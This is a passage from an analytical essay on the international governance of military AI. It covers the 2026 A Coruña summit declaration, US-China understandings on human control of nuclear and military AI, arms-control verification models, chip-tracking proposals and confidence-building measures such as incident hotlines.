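Only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit signed the declaration at first. By late February 2026, 40 had signed. By July, the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* listed 45 signatories, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea and Ukraine.

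Delegates gave Reuters several reasons for the low number. Tension between the United States and Europe made some governments wary of signing joint statements. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which states wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves while rivals moved fast. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

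RSIS adds that the summit lost momentum because Spain held it later than planned. The dispute over Greenland, which Trump had threatened to annex, peaked in the weeks before the summit. RSIS rejects the idea that states had simply moved their efforts to the UN, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI and meant them to support the summits.

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have published a detailed reason for staying out. The American decision is easy to understand, since it came four weeks after Hegseth told commanders in his strategy to put speed first. The administration has also continued to oppose international rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported.

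China had already declined to endorse the Seoul document, which was more specific than the one it had endorsed in The Hague. The Seoul text contained the clause on nuclear weapons, which may have deterred Beijing. The clause can't explain why China also stayed out in A Coruña, because the 2026 document omits it. A commission set up by the earlier summits had recommended a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS notes that the A Coruña text includes none of these.

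The fall from more than 60 endorsements to 45 is the best evidence that a leading state's departure reduces support, and it could fit either the capability or the diplomatic explanation. But China is also a leading AI power, and endorsements rose when it dropped out in 2024. The difference may be that the United States has far more allies and used to spend time persuading them. Even this is uncertain, because the quarrel over Greenland and the more concrete text coincided with the US departure.

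The states that stayed still produced a document without American help, and about a dozen of America's closest allies signed it without waiting for Washington. The 45 states make up 23 percent of the UN's membership, which is too few to call this a cascade. It is also unclear whether anyone will host a fourth summit.

### Did China fill the gap?

China has made plenty of proposals for governing military AI. In 2021 it submitted a paper on regulating military AI to the Geneva convention. Global Times lists the paper's main principles as no pursuit of absolute military advantage, meaningful human control, and full compliance with the laws of war. In 2023 Beijing announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, asking the major powers in particular to be prudent with military AI. Global Times contrasts this with American policy, citing an American strike that hit a school in Iran in February 2026.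 It implies that AI was to blame but gives no evidence that AI chose the target.

China's votes and signatures are less impressive. It abstained on the autonomous weapons resolutions in 2023 and 2025 and rejected the last two summit documents. If China had wanted to take over from the United States in A Coruña, it could have signed a voluntary text that largely matched its own stated principles.

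China's 2022 proposal in Geneva is also very narrow. It suggested banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which would be lethal, work without any human involvement, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon. If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would still allow one with an off switch. So China can say it supports a ban while developing almost any autonomous weapon it is likely to want.

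China has therefore filled some of the gap with statements but has done little of the diplomatic work. Middle powers have done more. Their efforts include the summits, the Austrian resolutions and an April 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that drew 144 states. The Dutch and South Korean resolution of 2025 called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. None of these countries leads in AI, yet they have kept the subject on the agenda for years. But they haven't persuaded the United States, China or Russia to accept a limit that any of the three opposes.

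Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports two views on how to make rules for military AI. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, thinks a global convention is unrealistic for now. He says countries broadly agree on the principles, including human control over the use of force. He would like Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, argues that the United States and China should lead the rule-making because they are the dominant AI powers, and he sees no reason to wait for Europe.

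### What Biden and Xi agreed about nuclear weapons

The closest the United States and China have come to a shared rule on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published these points in nearly the same words.

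The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform that decision, so a president could still get a missile warning and a recommended response from an AI. It also doesn't set a minimum time for the human to think or define what counts as control.

Example and diplomacy both seem to have helped. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Xi did so six months later. But he probably gave up nothing, since there is no sign that he wanted to let a machine make the decision. An AI that could launch missiles by itself would also weaken the Communist Party's control over the armed forces.

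In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. According to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, including the United States and China, whose leaders had made the Lima statement. Those two governments were willing to state their own policy but not to let other states demand it of them.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

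At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI rather than limit it. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the two sides will hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", though this is not one of the eight items.

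The White House wording was almost the same but used "super intelligence" instead of "AI". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese list uses "AI" and doesn't mention any agreement on the term. If the two governments report an agreement about a name differently, they may well do the same with a more important agreement.

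Neither text defines an AI incident or specifies whether a failure in a military system would count as one. The leaders' public statements also differed. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called for keeping its development "always under human control", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

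### Three versions of the November understanding

The understanding on military AI came out of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19. Most of what outsiders know about its military part comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, and he described it in more than one way. According to The Straits Times, he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. He also said the technology shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human.

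If humans had to be involved in every military decision, the American navy would have to give up the automatic mode of its Phalanx guns, which can detect and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. Neither military is likely to accept a rule that strict. If a human only had to be involved in launching a major operation, the rule would hardly limit autonomous weapons at all, because a general could approve an invasion and let software choose every target after that.

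The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) presents it as Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and doesn't tie this to military decisions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints a similar line from Xinhua alongside Bessent's statement, but only Bessent mentions the military.

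Trump added that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work.

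### Capability, example or a bargain?

The United States and China are talking to each other because of their military capabilities. An understanding about autonomous weapons between less capable states, such as Austria and Panama, wouldn't reassure anyone. But the terms include nothing that China had resisted, which suggests that the American lead didn't give Washington leverage. China had endorsed human control in its 2021 paper, and the Pentagon had required human judgment since 2012, so each side agreed to a position it had already taken.

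Another possible explanation is a bargain over chips. Beijing wanted to prevent more export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and an agreeable statement about military AI could have been an easy way to please Trump. However, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American restriction on advanced chips took effect on the day the two leaders met, so if China did offer restraint in exchange for chips, it got a bad deal. The Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen thinks Xi simply wanted to "keep talking".

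The best explanation for what happened in November is therefore a shared interest that required little of either side, though it also helped that both leaders wanted a friendly summit. The 2024 nuclear statement resulted more from example and patient diplomacy. Neither is an example of a technological leader imposing its rules on a rival.

Capability still matters. Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of a critical state implies that a country's restraint doesn't count for much unless it can build the weapon. But it doesn't have to be first. China trails in AI models, and any serious rule still needs its consent. The United States would be just as critical if it slowed down and lost some of its lead. It would lose that position only if it fell so far behind that other states no longer cared what it did.

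The lead could matter more in a bargain where the United States offered to give up something valuable in return for Chinese limits. The Senate's vote for missile defenses helped produce the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty through such a trade. Trump hasn't tried one with AI. So the recent record shows that a lead doesn't produce rules by itself, but not how much a government could get by trading away part of its lead.

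Diplomatic work has limits too, since the American pledge against anti-satellite tests never won over Russia or China.

### Signing a norm and obeying it

Counting signatures can make a norm look stronger than it is. Iceland signed the A Coruña document, but it has no army, so its promise to use military AI responsibly doesn't restrain anyone. Ukraine's signature is much more informative about the norm, because Ukraine is fighting a war with partly self-guiding drones. Its use of them may well be consistent with the document, since a pilot usually picks the target first.

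States can also obey a norm they refuse to sign, as the United States largely did with land mines. It didn't sign the A Coruña document, yet its directive requires a formal review of autonomous weapons, and some signatories probably have no such review. The Pentagon also says it doesn't want weapons that work without human involvement. If this is true, the refusal to sign has so far changed American diplomacy more than American weapons.

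It is hard to know whether governments follow their own rules on military AI. The Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the weapons that have gone through its review or of any that failed it, and China publishes even less. A government can also follow the wording of a rule about human involvement while ignoring its purpose. If officers in Gaza did approve some targets after about 20 seconds, as +972 reported, a human was involved in each of those decisions but had little time to judge the target.

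A norm has clearly affected a state's behavior only when the state gives up something it wanted. A state might, for example, keep a drone that works badly under jamming because the better version would choose its own targets. There seems to be no public case of the United States or China doing this because of an international norm. Both may have done it privately, or neither may have faced the choice yet, since today's systems are often too unreliable for commanders to want them without supervision. As the systems improve, commanders will have more reason to remove human supervision, and promises to keep it will be harder to honor than they are now.

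## Which kinds of restraint can be made credible and checked?

If the United States and China each promised to keep a human in charge of every autonomous weapon, each would want proof that the other was doing so. The best proof would come from letting each side's engineers study the other's weapons. But in learning how the weapons pick their targets, the engineers would also learn how to fool them.

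*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states seldom limit their arms because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also reveal other things, such as the weak points in a base's defenses. Fear of cheating alone can't explain this, because a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

### How much inspection is enough?

A deal can work only if inspections catch cheating often enough to deter it but don't reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal.

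Suppose Brask would gain 6 by cheating undetected and lose 9 if Arden caught it. Brask can expect no gain from cheating once Arden has a 40 percent chance of catching it. If each inspection has a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, Arden needs five inspections, which together have a 41 percent chance of finding one.

Suppose also that attacking Brask would leave Arden 13 worse off than keeping the peace, but that each inspection reduces that loss by 2. Brask can safely accept up to six inspections, so the two countries can agree on five or six. If each inspection reduced the loss by 3, Brask could safely accept only four, and no deal would be possible.

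In Coe and Vaynman's example, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended. To prove the suspension, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him to inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

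Coe and Vaynman think full inspections would have prevented the war if the inspections hadn't endangered Saddam. That may be too optimistic, because many people in Washington had other reasons for wanting him gone.

Democracies have secrets to protect too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

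### Missiles, data centers and robot boats

Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, so the superpowers could limit those without inspectors. The INF Treaty covered smaller missiles that moved on trucks, often at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections, with sensors that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

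One Soviet missile banned by the treaty looked the same from outside as a permitted one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Researchers are still improving such methods. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) demonstrates a detector with no programmable parts where someone could hide a trick. It gives the inspector only a few counts, enough to accept or reject a warhead.

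A large data center is easy to see but much harder to inspect without learning secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a certain size. An inspector might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. That information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power and how its best laboratory trains models.

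Daley's answer is "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can show that inspectors learned whether it complied and little else. He thinks nobody yet knows whether this would work against a determined government. Better AI could also extract more secrets from the same records, including records inspectors collected years earlier. Countries would then share less, so their rivals would have more doubts about compliance and demand more access.

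Human control of a weapon is probably the hardest of the three to check. A robot boat that waits for an officer's approval before firing can look identical to one that doesn't. The difference may be a single software setting, which the navy could change after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI has no equivalent of the neutron test, and that methods for examining the inside of a model are not yet good enough to settle a dispute.

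Arden could offer tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack, to be opened after a disputed incident. Sharing these records would reveal less than sharing the boat's full software, but they would still not show whether the officer had time to think.

### Making a promise costly to break

When inspection isn't enough, a state can try to make its promises believable in other ways. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They describe four kinds of costly signal, plus "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the option of breaking the promise.

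| Method | How it works | AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state pays a penalty if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to use AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not punish a broken promise to a rival |
| Sunk costs | The state pays now, whatever it does later | Paying for research on making models follow published rules | An aggressive state would pay too |
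| Installment costs | The state keeps paying in future, whatever it does | Funding that research every year | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible costs | The state pays now and recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Keeping AI chips in a foreign country that could seize them | The loss may be too small, or the state may take the chips back by force |
| Foreclosure guarantee | The state can no longer do what it promised not to do | Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The state may have other weapons without this limit |

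A simplified version of their model shows why spending money in advance proves little. Suppose Arden would lose 20 if Brask attacked preventively, and could later gain 50 by dominating Brask. A peaceful Arden would spend up to 20 to reassure Brask and avoid the attack, but an aggressive Arden would spend up to 70, because it would also gain the 50 later. Brask therefore can't tell from the amount spent whether Arden is peaceful or aggressive.

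A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is 60, even an aggressive Arden is better off keeping its word. But if AI raises the gain from domination to 200, the same penalty no longer deters Arden. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A very powerful state might also care less about its reputation, because it would need other countries less.

The type shift problem is that a state's aims can change. A new president may want different things, or the same president may become more ambitious once domination looks possible. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and keeping up regular diplomacy, but they accept that no single measure would be enough.

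They are more hopeful about reassuring a rival that isn't sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage or would misuse it. Such a rival needs only enough reassurance to decide against war, perhaps just until it catches up. The power shift problem should also be smaller for an ordinary weapon like a robot boat, because breaking the promise wouldn't let Arden dominate anyone.

### Do democracies make more believable promises?

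Democracies are easier to monitor than closed states because their legislatures debate budgets, reporters look for secret programs, and courts can force officials to explain themselves. Coe and Vaynman expect arms control to be easier between open states than between an open state and a closed one. They also expect inspections to be less dangerous for a country if private companies own the relevant sites and much about the country is already public.

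Openness is one-sided when a democracy faces a closed rival. China can learn a lot about American military AI from congressional hearings, while the United States has no comparable source on China. American officials saw the same disadvantage in the Cold War, so they wanted inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted.

An open government can still deceive its rivals, as the FBI and the Army deceived Moscow about American germ weapons for more than a year after Nixon renounced them. A rival also may not believe what it reads.

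Elections also make a democracy's promises less durable. The United States agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear program under President Obama in 2015 and left the agreement under President Trump in 2018, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. An authoritarian leader doesn't face such elections but can reverse a policy without public debate, as Khrushchev did when he ended the Soviet nuclear test moratorium with a day's notice.

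Congress could make American promises more durable by requiring the president to consult it before using force. Legislators have introduced several bills to strengthen its role, but none has passed. Patell and Guest point out that a 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A quick attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. A president can also limit notice of some covert operations to eight members of Congress.

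A democracy's promises therefore seem easier to check than an autocracy's, but they do not clearly last longer. A democracy gains more from an inspection agreement with a closed rival than from an exchange of promises, because the rival already sees much of what the democracy does.

### Limits on use, deployment, testing and development

A state can stop at different points between having an idea for a weapon and using it in war. The table gives rough judgments for military AI, based on the historical cases and the technical research.

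| What the state gives up | Can it detect a rival's cheating? | How quickly can it resume? | What could cheating cost it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the system in certain ways | Sometimes, but usually afterward, and it may be hard to prove what a human decided | Almost at once | A dangerous surprise, especially in a nuclear crisis |
| Deploying it | Often for new ships or missiles, rarely for new software in old ones | Days to months, if it keeps the system ready | A temporary military disadvantage |
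| Testing it | Often for large outdoor tests, rarely for simulations | Weeks to months, if it keeps its staff and test sites | Less knowledge of what works |
| Developing it | Often for a huge data center, rarely for a small one or for research | Months to years | A long disadvantage, because the rival keeps what it learned |

Limits on development do the most to prevent a dangerous technology from existing, but they are the riskiest for a state to adopt alone. The Soviet biological weapons program shows how much a rival can do in secret when a treaty has no inspections. Limits on use are much safer for the state that adopts them, since it keeps the weapon, but they reassure rivals less because the state can change its mind during a war.

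Limits on testing have the best record of the four, thanks to the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. They may not work as well for AI, because a military can test targeting software on a computer, where other countries can't easily detect the test.

### Keeping a way back

Hedges make restraint less risky by letting a state recover if its rival cheats. In the original story, Arden caught up six months too late because it needed 18 months to rebuild its program. If keeping a small production line open had cut that to ten months, Arden would have caught up two months before Brask had enough boats to matter.

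A country can also hedge by continuing defensive research. Nixon kept vaccine research when he gave up germ weapons, and a country that renounced AI-guided cyberattacks could still use AI to find and fix flaws in its own networks. But tools that find flaws can also be used to exploit them. A rival may see defensive research or an idle factory as preparation for breaking the promise.

A limit above zero also gives each side some protection if the other cheats. Coe and Vaynman note that capping a state at 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than banning them, because a few hidden bombs matter less when both sides already have many. Arden and Brask might likewise find it easier to agree on 20 robot boats each than on none.

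In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) argues that a century of American arms control has repeatedly put the United States at a disadvantage. The germ weapons treaty supports her complaint about trusting rivals too much. But cheating doesn't always bring a useful advantage. A contributor to an American Academy of Arts & Sciences publication argues that American monitoring and timely responses helped stop Russia from gaining a clear military advantage through its violations. The United States could respond because it had kept its own forces and factories.

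### Can anyone verify a limit on AI development?

Most proposals for limiting AI development rely on controlling chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals and divides chip control into three parts: monitoring the chips in known data centers, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. The paper concludes that the first two are technically possible, because inspectors could cut the power to a known site as a last resort, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the equipment for them. It doesn't consider whether governments would accept these controls. Much of the production is in Taiwan, which would make it politically difficult to include China.

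Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of verification. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had located data centers holding only 15 percent of them, although it was looking just for large sites. The owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, are unknown.

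Researchers have suggested ways to check what the chips at known sites are doing without seeing everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints. The two countries wouldn't need to agree on a processor that both trust, but the method can't find undeclared data centers.

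*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists ordinary inspections as ready to use now, but notes that they take a lot of labor and can't monitor a site continuously. The strongest proposed system, which would use surprise visits and constant monitoring to catch active deception, isn't feasible yet. Controls built into the chips themselves might take several more years to develop.

A limit on chips may also require a limit on research, since better methods can produce the same model with fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a research limit, including protected whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Scher warns that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to let the other search its laboratories.

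Governments will have to decide how much checking is enough, because technical progress won't settle it. Daley points out that when Washington demanded seven nuclear test inspections a year in 1963 and Moscow offered three, neither number came from seismologists. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to treat every possible way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

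### Could governments lose the chance to restrain AI later?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that if governments wait to restrain AI development until it becomes clearly dangerous, they may no longer be able to. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch far more computers. A state that deleted its model couldn't prove that it had kept no copy, since the model may fit on a portable drive.

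Training is also getting more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, it would need only 10,000 in about two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. Satellites start to miss data centers at around 10,000 chips.

Barnett classifies better training methods and the release of dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. He thinks governments could more easily reverse a refusal to accept inspections or the political influence of AI companies. Because nobody knows when the point of no return will come, he recommends acting early, while the burden is small.

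These are one researcher's judgments, and his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. His estimates also span a wide range, so the timing is uncertain. Even so, a state that wants to keep the option of an agreed limit on development has to start tracking chips before it knows whether it will need one. Tracking chips would commit it to much less than slowing down unilaterally.

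### What rivals can do without limiting AI

Confidence-building measures, such as the dialogue and incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September, are more modest. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these two steps include no verification or enforcement and don't change who is ahead in AI. They are meant to keep a conflict from escalating by accident.

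Lawfare suggests two Cold War models for AI: the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, and a 1971 agreement in which each side promised to tell the other about accidents involving nuclear weapons. American presidents can adopt measures like these without congressional approval, which makes them easier to start but easier to abandon.

Better communication can help a bargain last. In the repeated game, a hotline that cleared up half of the false alarms would raise the bargain's chance of surviving 20 periods from 36 to 60 percent.

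In September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published more detailed ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarizes them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure.

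Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also proposed protecting energy, finance and health care, and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Some of these ideas, such as a ban on certain cyberattacks, go beyond confidence-building because they limit what a military can do. The ban would also be hard to check, because a country may not know who attacked it, let alone whether a human approved the attack.

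Jiang calls for a shared definition of "meaningful human control," which would restrict nothing by itself but would make it harder for the two governments to use the same words for different policies. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has no such definition. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the dialogue has already produced separate American and Chinese lists of AI terms so that each side can see what the other means.

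Critics doubt that a hotline would work when it was most needed. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Sisson and Jiang worry about cyberattacks that might leave only minutes to respond.

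A state could also use the hotline to lie, for example by calling a deliberate attack an accident. Beijing could make the hotline more useful by authorizing officers in advance to confirm that an incident had happened and that they were investigating it. Even that would require China's leaders to give junior officers more freedom than they usually do.
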